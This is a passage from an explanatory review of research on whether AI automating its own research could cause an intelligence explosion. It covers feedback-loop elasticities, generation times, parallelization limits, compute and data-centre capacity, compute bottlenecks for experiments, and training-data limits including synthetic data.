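The loop can speed up before AI takes over all research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to make progress accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute.

They divide the loop into three links:

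1. More research effort makes software more efficient.
2. More efficient software makes AI more capable.
3. More capable AI adds to research effort.

The strength of each link is measured as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The loop sustains an acceleration if the product of the three elasticities is above 1, so one weak link can hold back the loop.

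For the first link, they estimate that software efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, which gives a value of 1. For the second, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall AI capability. Each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

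A rough calculation from reports of how much AI helps engineers puts the actual figure at around 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by only about half. This feedback loop is too weak to sustain acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

This conclusion could change with better data. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year, rather than threefold. At that rate, if research inputs still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. But research inputs may also be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Counting that growth would raise the threshold again.

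Two of the paper's authors work at METR, which evaluates AI systems. In a note about the paper, METR (2026) says that the third link is the most uncertain, that the estimates are a first draft and that an extended, rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

The links can also weaken once an acceleration has begun. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's compute use to almost nothing, training becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They think spurts are likely because AI will be better at some parts of the work than others, and particularly good at the parts where it can easily check whether a change has worked.

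A spurt could also be narrow, as in Chalmers's correlation obstacle. Progress could speed up in coding and mathematics, where results are easy to check, while the wider economy changes much less.

### Tasks that stay with people

Any work left to people limits how much research can speed up, but their share of the work could keep shrinking. Tadepalli models research in which AI takes over more and more tasks but never all of them, and shows that progress can still accelerate indefinitely.

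The limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for less work on another. If no substitution is possible and a tenth of the work still needs humans, research can reach at most ten times its original level, as in the earlier example. At Tadepalli's main value of 0.61, the limit is about 370 times the original level. As AI takes over more tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the ones that are left, and the limit rises further.

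For a lasting acceleration, two things have to improve fast enough:

- **Capability**, the share of research tasks that AI can do. If it improves too slowly, the tasks left to people hold everything back.
- **Efficiency**, the amount of research AI produces from a given amount of compute on the tasks it can already do. If it improves too slowly, a fixed number of AI workers has to cover more and more tasks.

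Each has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. Fast progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other.

Tadepalli estimates the capability return from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Given the wide distribution of task lengths in METR's software test, each doubling of the length AI can manage automates about 60% of the work still left to people. Tadepalli attributes only 46% of the trend in task length to software, because growth in compute explains part of it. This gives a capability return of 3.45.

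The efficiency return is only 1.07. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies, which Tadepalli uses to measure research input, has grown about 2.4-fold. If either growth rate is slightly off, the true return could be below 1.

To allow for errors in all the inputs, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from their plausible ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. The 49% depends on the ranges chosen, so it is not the probability that an explosion will happen. The draws are more useful for finding which measurement matters most. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

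This suggests that hard-to-automate tasks are a smaller obstacle than they first appear, provided AI keeps taking them over. The evidence that it will is indirect, because the estimate assumes that a task's length is a good guide to whether AI can do it. The work that people find hardest to hand over may not be the longest. For example, a short decision about which project to pursue could remain hard to automate for years. The model also includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, so it leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments.

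### Software and hardware together

The models described so far hold the stock of chips constant. Over several years, AI could also help design better chips, and the revenue from better AI could pay for more of them. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues consider what could happen if abundant AI labour also speeds up technological progress outside AI and the production of goods and services.

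The model links several feedback loops. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1% improvement in either software or hardware speeds up research in the same field by 0.7% and in the other field by 0.4%. Either loop would fade on its own, because 0.7 is below 1. But if software and hardware both improve by 1%, research in each speeds up by 1.1%, so progress accelerates.

With more than two loops, the calculation uses a table of how strongly each input speeds up the growth of every other input. Cunningham and colleagues explain that growth accelerates when the table's largest eigenvalue, a single number for the combined strength of the loops, is above 1. According to Chan and colleagues, sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion in the model even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

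A weak software loop therefore doesn't rule out an explosion, though one that depends on new hardware would probably start more slowly.

### How long training delays each round

In the basic equation, improvement is continuous, and each gain immediately helps produce the next. But real AI development moves in rounds, because developers have to train each new version before it can help. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of a round the generation time and argues that it largely determines how explosive growth can be.

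Suppose each round of improvement takes three months and adds the square of the current level to that level. Starting from 1, the level is 2 after three months, then 6, then 42, and 1,806 after a year. Under the continuous version of this rule, the level reaches infinity after three months. Growth in rounds can be faster than any exponential, but it can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the rounds keep getting shorter.

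Ord proves a general version of this. Growth reaches infinity in finite time only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. The first condition holds if each round takes half as long as the last, but not if the rounds shrink to a half, a third, a quarter of the original length, and so on. If the rounds shorten fast enough, even the same small gain each time is sufficient.

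Nobody expects infinite growth, but the same reasoning affects more modest forecasts. In the 17-month example, the third doubling takes only 2.6 months, which is less than a three-month training run. If every doubling needed such a run, the third and later ones would take three months each. Nine doublings would then take about 29 months, and progress would end up only 1.5 times as fast as at the start, instead of more than ten times.

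That calculation assumes that each run produces exactly one doubling. If enough AI researchers prepared a run, it might produce several, and progress could still speed up even if runs did not get shorter.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, points out that better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. Developers could use some of those gains to shorten training instead of making the next model more capable. Davidson and Houlden tried this in their simulation. Each time the pace of software progress doubled, training time halved, which used up one doubling of software improvement. The chances of making three or ten years' progress in one year each changed by no more than two percentage points.

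Ord objects that this version of the simulation sets no minimum on training time. If progress became ten times as fast, a three-month training run would have to shrink to about nine days, and faster progress would require still shorter runs. He thinks generation times will almost certainly stop falling at some point. Some self-improvement loops already take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around it. But rewriting those tools improves only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so the gains would soon run out unless the model itself also improved.

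Ord expects the growth rate in an intelligence explosion to climb as AI shortens each round of improvement, hold steady at a high level once the rounds cannot get any shorter, and then fall as AI approaches some limit on its capability. Long training runs could prevent runaway growth, but even a steady tenfold speedup would bring a decade of progress every year.

He also warns against judging an explosion from a short stretch of data. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would be faster than exponential, but it would not show that growth was heading towards infinity. In his model, no measurement over a limited period can settle that question, because faster growth later can offset slower growth at one stage. He suggests that AI companies report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

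### Limits to parallel work

The basic equation also assumes that doubling the number of researchers has the same proportional effect however many there already are. Taken literally, this means that a large enough workforce could make any amount of progress in an arbitrarily short time.

The economist Phil Trammell considers this implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he gives the example of trying to increase a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double it in ten minutes. They would have to find, build and test possible improvements, probably several times, and some of these steps can't begin until others have finished.

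AI research has similar limits. A training run is a long series of calculations, many of which depend on the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at the same time, but don't necessarily make each run shorter. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating work and build on one another's results, so a million AI researchers are useful only if a person or system can divide the work among them.

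Trammell therefore adds a second quantity to the model, which he calls parallelization technology. It includes anything that helps more researchers work usefully at once, such as software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology. If the technology improves as fast as the AI workforce grows, the basic model's result still holds. If it lags somewhat behind, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If it lags far enough behind, automation raises the growth rate but doesn't make it keep rising.

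This weakens the case for acceleration that rests on past values of r. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers usually limited past progress more than difficulty coordinating them did, so historical data contain little information about what would happen with millions of researchers. An r below 1 would still count against an explosion with fixed inputs, but an r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict one. Chan and colleagues add that researchers have tested these growth models against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

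AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, partly because new copies can share code and experimental records from the start. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-off increase in how many can work together. But copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes and have the same ideas, so a thousand of them may explore fewer possibilities than a thousand people would. Trammell thinks developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

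Researchers could measure how much this limit matters. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat one another's work. Running the test again with better coordination tools would show how much larger developers can make the groups before that happens.

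## Computing power: how much exists and whether research would run short of it

Coordinating millions of AI researchers only becomes a problem if a company has enough chips to run them. By rough estimates, the largest AI companies already have enough. But AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and the supply of chips doesn't grow just because there are more researchers.

### The stock of AI chips

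Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates in its *AI Chip Sales* database how many AI chips the main manufacturers have sold. It measures the chips' computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many calculations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The database covers only chips made for AI, not the processors in phones and home computers.

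Total computing capacity had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. In November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total would be about 36 million in December 2026.

The computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT. Since 2024 it has grown more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year, which means it doubles about every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between two generations of chips. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its latest financial quarter, in July.

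All these figures are estimates based on company accounts, analysts and press reports. For most of them, the upper end of the 90% interval is about twice the lower end. The totals include chips that customers have received but not yet installed.

No single company has most of the world's AI compute. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a ninth of the world total. Epoch AI thinks the frontier companies together probably use less than half of the total.

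Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Extra chips are therefore one possible cause of any recent acceleration in these companies' work.

The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than raw computing power. Generating tokens quickly requires fast memory and good connections between chips as well as fast arithmetic. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses an index that accounts for these factors, and compares the 4.6-fold rise in inference capacity with a 2.6-fold rise in computing power. If experiments depend mainly on raw computing power, the number of AI workers per unit of experiment compute could rise by almost 80% a year even without better software.

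### The largest data centres

Epoch AI also uses satellite images, permits and other records to estimate the size of 99 AI data centres. Their computing equipment can draw 15.7 gigawatts in total. With cooling and other overheads the figure is 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. These were the five with the most power in late November 2026:

| Data centre | Power for computing equipment (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
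|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle (Anthropic and Amazon) | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 |

The ranking changes quickly. Early in November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, at 946 megawatts. About 80% of the estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so sites of similar size could be in the wrong order.

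In August 2024 the largest site had only 80,000 H100-equivalents. The record has since doubled about every seven months, according to Epoch AI. A larger site makes it easier to train a more capable model. It can also run many smaller jobs at once, including experiments and copies of finished models.

### How many AI researchers one company could run

Chan and colleagues divided OpenAI's 10 trillion tokens a day by the 500,000 tokens that a day of research takes, which gave their estimate of 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

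Both inputs are old for a fast-moving field. The method comes from an October 2025 article, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, and the token count comes from a test that Wijk and colleagues had published by May 2025. If OpenAI's capacity has since grown 4.6-fold, like the world's capacity to run agents, the estimate would be about 90 million. But newer agents may use many more tokens a day, because they reason for longer and pass parts of a task to other agents. If token use has grown just as fast, the estimate would still be 20 million.

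An estimate of the world's total capacity provides a rough check on OpenAI's figure of 10 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI calculated that the AI chips in use in late 2025 could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6, or 43 trillion to 1,700 trillion a day. OpenAI has about a ninth of the chips, which would produce between 5 trillion and 190 trillion a day, so its figure is near the low end. That is reasonable because chips generate tokens more slowly when the model has to keep more text in view, and agents usually keep a lot in view, including code and earlier results.

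The division counts a run of up to eight hours as a researcher's day, whether or not the run produced anything useful. The result is therefore the number of expert-level AI researchers that OpenAI could run if each cost about as much to run as the models in the test.

The workforce would be very large even under much less favourable assumptions. If an expert-level AI needed ten times as much computing power to run, and the company used only a fifth of its capacity for research, it could still run 400,000 AI researchers, compared with the thousands of people it employs.

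The same chips look scarce when they are needed for experiments. If all of OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents were available, 20 million AI researchers would have about one chip for every twelve of them, whereas a staff of 2,000 people would have 850 chips each. The AI researchers would have even fewer in practice, because some of the chips have to run them.

### What happens when only thinking increases

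How much this shortage would slow research depends on the elasticity of substitution, here between thinking and experiments. Economists often use a formula called a constant-elasticity production function:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- **F** is effective research effort.
- **K** is experiment compute.
- **L** is research labour, from people or AI.
- **γ** (gamma) is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1.
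- **σ** (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution.

When σ is exactly 1, ρ is zero and the formula takes a simpler form, K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose labour and compute both start at 1 and have equal weights. Labour then rises a thousandfold while compute stays fixed. The results for three elasticities are:

- σ = 0.5: F = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1,000) ≈ 2
- σ = 1: F = √1,000 ≈ 32
- σ = 2: F = (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)² ≈ 266

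At an elasticity of 0.5, research is like a project that spends half its time on thinking and half on running experiments, one after the other. If the thinking became instantaneous, the project would still take half as long as before. At an elasticity of 2, researchers can replace most experiments with better planning or analysis, so extra thinking helps much more.

The difference grows as the workforce does. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise.

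| Elasticity (σ) | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 266 | 250,000 | none |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for AI that improves itself on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates under the usual condition that r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. If σ equals 1, extra labour has less effect, so r has to be higher. With equal weights on labour and compute, r has to be above 2, and Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 are all below that.

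If σ is below 1, growth can accelerate indefinitely only if discoveries get easier as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

Research could still speed up a lot despite a ceiling. At an elasticity of 0.83, a thousand times as much labour would make research about ten times as fast. Research would slow again as discoveries became harder, so the strength of the bottleneck affects both whether an explosion begins and how long it lasts.

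### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity (σ) from how AI companies responded to changing prices. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company trying to limit its costs will use more compute per employee. The size of that shift shows how easily compute can replace labour. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in relative wages leads to about 2% more research compute per employee.

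Their data consist of 27 yearly observations, covering OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024.

Compute became much cheaper relative to labour over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. In the baseline model, which treats research compute as a quantity of calculations, the elasticity is 2.58. That would make thinking and compute strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

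The result reverses if experiments have to grow with the company's largest models. Training runs grew so quickly that the cost of a full-sized experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies paid for the larger experiments and did not replace them with more staff. This version of the model gives an elasticity of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing unless the company also runs more large experiments.

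Neither estimate is reliable. AI companies rarely publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year. Their headcounts include operations staff, and many of their wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

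The one-third ratio is a particular problem for the version with large experiments. It fixes the number of these experiments a company can run, which is one of the two inputs the model is supposed to compare. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the close fit to the data is little evidence for this version.

The baseline model has better data, but if it were correct, the estimate should not have changed when the size of training runs was added to the calculation, and it fell from 2.58 to about zero. The disagreement therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with AI models.

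### Advances that pay off only at scale

Part of the answer comes from research into why AI software has improved so quickly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares older and newer model designs. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter explains the results and what they could mean for an intelligence explosion.

One comparison was between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. To match a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ calculations, an LSTM would need 6.3 times as much compute. To match one trained with 3 × 10¹⁶ calculations, it would need 26 times as much. Between those two points, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the transformer's advantage by about 2.6.

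Extending the trend to 10²³ calculations gives a total gain of more than 20,000 times. Most of it comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The remaining improvements contributed very little, and their benefits did not grow with scale.

This affects how much credit researchers should get for past progress. A company that adopted the transformer, made no further discoveries and bought more chips every year would still have seen its efficiency rise compared with an LSTM. In a software intelligence explosion, training compute stays roughly constant, so this source of progress would disappear. Growth models in which past progress comes from research effort would therefore overestimate what AI researchers could achieve without more chips.

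The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments used no more than 10¹⁸ calculations, so the figure for 10²³ is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. They ran no experiments on better data and left out improvements made after pretraining. Their results imply that efficiency improves about 2.2-fold a year, while the best guess in the Epoch AI essay for all software progress is tenfold. Better training data may account for much of the difference, and its benefits may depend less on scale. Capabilities had also improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if most advances need larger training runs.

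AI researchers might get round this bottleneck in two ways. They could look for a new design whose advantage grows rapidly with scale and apply it to the largest training runs their chips allow, or they could make many improvements that work equally well at any scale. The essay suggests that both are probably hard, because otherwise people would probably have done them already. But the fact that people haven't done them is weaker evidence about what millions of AI researchers could find.

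The author also corrects an error in the opposite direction. Some earlier estimates of r assumed that software efficiency improves only threefold a year, and assuming a tenfold improvement would raise those estimates considerably. Overall, the author considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than before, but does not think compute rules it out.

### Whether small experiments could be enough

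Economists' estimates of the elasticity of substitution in other industries suggest a severe bottleneck. One puts the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. An Epoch AI post argued that a value like this would stop a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. With equal weights, such a value would limit AI software progress to about six times its current speed, even with unlimited AI researchers.

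Tom Davidson responds to this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), where he doubts that measurements from manufacturing apply to AI research. The ratio of labour to capital often varies only about twofold in the manufacturing data, while an intelligence explosion could change it by a factor of thousands or millions. The measurements also cover the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers more intelligent or faster at thinking. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company instead of the median one.

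Estimates over longer periods tend to show a weaker bottleneck, because businesses eventually change how they work to make use of plentiful labour. A factory might take years or decades to do this. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. That seems optimistic, since a new way of doing research would need testing.

His most direct reply is that better software lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train twice as many trial models of a given capability. The number of experiments would then rise during a software explosion, even though the number of chips would not.

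Critics answer that the useful experiments are the ones close in size to the company's largest models. If a useful test needs 1% of the company's compute, the company can run 100 at once, however efficient its software becomes. More efficient software improves each trial model, but it improves the model the company is working on by the same proportion.

Some experience from AI companies supports the critics. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. The reverse can also happen. Training a model to reason step by step works very well with larger models but would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so researchers who tested it only on small models might have given up on it.

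Davidson argues that researchers could learn to predict large-scale results from smaller and smaller tests. They already do this to some extent by training a series of small models, plotting how the error falls as compute increases, and extending the curve. Gundlach and colleagues used the same method to argue that some advances need scale.

If better prediction made a test at a thousandth of full size as informative as a full-sized one, the same compute would allow a thousand times as many useful tests. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed gain of this kind doesn't change whether growth keeps accelerating. To change that, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at prediction as the software improves.

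Davidson also notes that over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of experiments that could be run at close to the largest size fell sharply. If such experiments were essential, he argues, software progress should have slowed, and it didn't.

Some advances help more in larger training runs, which weakens this argument. The growth of training runs may have kept measured software progress high even as large experiments became scarcer. In a software explosion, training runs would stop growing, but the number of possible large experiments would also stop shrinking. The past decade therefore can't show how fast research would go with a fixed stock of chips and a thousand times as many researchers.

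Economic estimates imply that progress has a limit somewhere between about 2 and 100 times today's speed, even with trillions of superintelligent researchers. Davidson also argues that any limit below 10 is implausible. With that much thinking available, researchers could choose experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early, improve every part of the code, and concentrate on kinds of progress that need little compute. This is a judgement informed by conversations with people in the field, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could simply accept a low limit.

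He concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. His earlier report with Daniel Eth assumed a value of 1, which he thinks is probably a little too high. Within this range, the bottleneck has little effect at first. With ten times as much labour, research effort rises 2.8-fold at σ = 0.83 and 3.2-fold at σ = 1. With a thousand times as much labour, research effort is three times as high at σ = 1 as at σ = 0.83, and with a million times as much it is about forty times as high.

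Davidson's estimate and the Epoch AI essay's are closer than their arguments suggest. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that efficiency could improve by a factor of 100,000 within a year on existing hardware, and the Epoch AI essay gives about 15% for an improvement of the same size. Both numbers are rough personal judgements. A far smaller explosion could still compress several years of progress into one.

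A company could also move chips between uses. If OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, stopping its main training runs would have given it four times as much compute for experiments. But it could do this only once, and it would not have been training new models in the meantime.

### How quickly the stock of chips can grow

New chips would relieve a shortage of compute for experiments, but their supply can grow only so fast. Demand for AI chips already exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Making more depends on the same years-long cycles of manufacturing and construction that slow any hardware loop.

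Money is another limit. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They can borrow or raise money from investors to spend more, but Epoch AI thinks producing chips at a much faster rate than today would require dramatic changes in the economy.

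Chips also need electricity and buildings. The chips sold by January 2026 would draw more than 10 gigawatts at full power, and a data centre typically needs about twice as much power as its chips. At the same efficiency, 36 million H100-equivalents would need almost 50 gigawatts.

Newer chips reduce this problem because they do more computation per unit of electricity. OpenAI's Abilene site has about 25% more computing power than New Carlisle, although its equipment draws about 20% less electricity. A company with a fixed power supply can therefore increase its computing power by replacing old chips with newer ones.

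The computing power of new chips sold each quarter has been doubling every nine months, but power capacity at the largest sites already under construction is due to grow more slowly. The biggest, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, less than twice the current capacity of Colossus 2. The five largest sites planned for 2027 and 2028 would have about 9.1 gigawatts between them, roughly double today's top five. To keep computing power growing at its recent pace, companies would have to use more efficient chips, build at more sites or start new projects soon.

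Even so, the stock of computing power could grow during an intelligence explosion. If it kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would nearly quadruple over the 17 months in Chan and colleagues' example. Suppose one company's experiment compute rose fourfold while its research labour rose a thousandfold. At an elasticity of 0.5, research effort would increase about eightfold, compared with twofold if compute stayed fixed. At an elasticity of 2, the extra chips would make much less difference, raising the increase from 266-fold to about 283-fold. But if useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, the company would get this benefit only if it used the new chips to run more experiments rather than to train larger models.

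## Data: how much exists and whether AI can make its own

Extra chips help a company train a better model only if it also has suitable data. AI companies have already trained on much of the good text people have put online. An AI that kept improving itself would therefore have to learn more and more from AI-generated data, which works much better for some skills than for others.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

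In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson separates three ways in which a company can run short of data:

- **Quantity** is the amount of data of a type the company already has. More encyclopedia articles would add to it.
- **Quality** is how well the data demonstrates a skill. An expert's step-by-step solution to a hard mathematics problem has higher quality than a student's muddled one.
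- **Coverage** is the range of skills and knowledge in the data. A collection of finished financial spreadsheets doesn't cover the process of building one.

Developers often sacrifice quantity for quality, because poor text wastes training time and can also reduce how much useful knowledge a model stores. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on synthetic data, cites an experiment in which seven parts of junk for every useful part cut a model's capacity for useful knowledge by a factor of 20.

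### The stock of human text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, made the best-known estimate of how much public text people have written, and later updated it with figures for 2024. They started with the web pages that Google indexes:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes per page ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

Accounting for uncertainty in all three inputs gives a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

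Villalobos and colleagues then made two adjustments, which roughly cancel out. They lowered their estimate because developers can use only 10–40% of web text without making their models noticeably worse. They then raised it because developers can train on the same text several times, which they treat as equivalent to having up to five times as much text. This gives an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

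The largest training sets in 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a single training run would use the whole stock after about four years. The full model gives a median date of 2028 for this, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the paper, describes that range as an 80% interval. The date is about a year earlier if companies train smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run.

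Larger sources of text would not delay this for long. Private posts and messages could raise the raw stock to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but that would postpone the date by only a year and a half, and training on them would seriously violate people's privacy. Ten million people writing full time could produce 70 trillion words a year, but that would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

The estimate still stands in late 2026. Chan and colleagues use it to argue that internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Companies have already noticed a shortage of good text. Davidson thinks this shortage held back progress in 2025, and that reinforcement learning made up the difference. *RePro* (2025) notes that standard filters discard much of the web text developers collect, and proposes training a language model to rewrite web text so that more of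 it is useful.

Companies also pay experts to produce data. Their spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models as training data.

Better data may explain much of what researchers have measured as software progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a model released almost six years later. If software efficiency had improved tenfold a year, the newer model would be about a million times as efficient, but the two designs don't look different enough to explain such a large gain. The essay attributes the gap partly to better data and partly to advances that pay off only at scale. If much of the past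 improvement came from experts and human writing, AI would need a replacement for them to keep up the same pace.

### Learning from results a computer can check

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned board games without any human games to copy. It started with the rules and played against itself, a method known as self-play, learning which moves tended to lead to a win. Its opponent improved as it did, so the games were always at the right level of difficulty. AlphaZero took only four hours of training to master chess, according to Transformer, though many games can run at once in that time.

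Self-play works in chess because the rules determine who has won. Reinforcement learning can train language models in a similar way when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Chan and colleagues cite the example of DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in 2025. An answer key contains no reasoning, so the model has to produce its own, which creates training data that no person wrote.

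The method is wasteful. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, a model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task, whereas a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice.

Reinforcement learning also needs a model that sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average, a thousand tries have a 63% chance of including at least one success. If it solves the problem once in a million tries, that chance is 0.1%, and the model will almost certainly learn nothing. Developers therefore train the model on human demonstrations first, so that it can sometimes do the task when reinforcement learning starts.

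AI can also set its own problems. The system in *It's All Training* made new problems from about 3,000 mathematics templates by changing the numbers and recalculating the answers. Villalobos and colleagues mention AlphaGeometry, which learned only from synthetic data produced by attempts to solve geometry problems. An AI can write many problems and keep those whose answers it can verify, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it.

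A large supply of problems is less useful if they all teach the same thing. For example, changing the numbers in an old template gives a model more practice with a method it already knows. To keep improving, the model needs problems slightly beyond its current ability. AlphaZero got these automatically from its opponent, but outside games, people still do much of the work of creating them. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes a company where one engineer spends about a week building each training environment to fix a single weakness in a leading model. The head of another such company told the publication *Transformer* that the work depends on experts who are in short supply.

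### Text that AI writes for other models

Most subjects have no ready set of correct answers, but AI can still turn what people have written into better training material. *It's All Training* tests how much this helps. Its system turned 58,698 Wikipedia articles, plus some cooking texts and other documents, into questions, reasoning and answers. It produced almost 80 billion tokens of synthetic text from about 80 million tokens of source text, roughly a thousand times as much.

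The researchers then trained three models of the same design, each with about 600 million parameters. One learned from the synthetic text, one from English Wikipedia and one from a collection of educational documents. The model trained on synthetic text scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher than the other two on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones, even though the other two had received extra training in answering questions.

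This shows that rewriting can help models learn much more from a fixed amount of human knowledge, at least for small models. It doesn't show that a model can improve itself this way, because a much stronger model wrote the examples that taught the system how to reason and answer. Training one model on the output of another, called distillation, is a good way to catch up, but the company with the best model has no stronger model to copy.

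### Model collapse

Training on AI-written text can also make models worse. In model collapse, each model in a series learns from the previous one's output and reflects the original data less accurately, until the latest model is useless.

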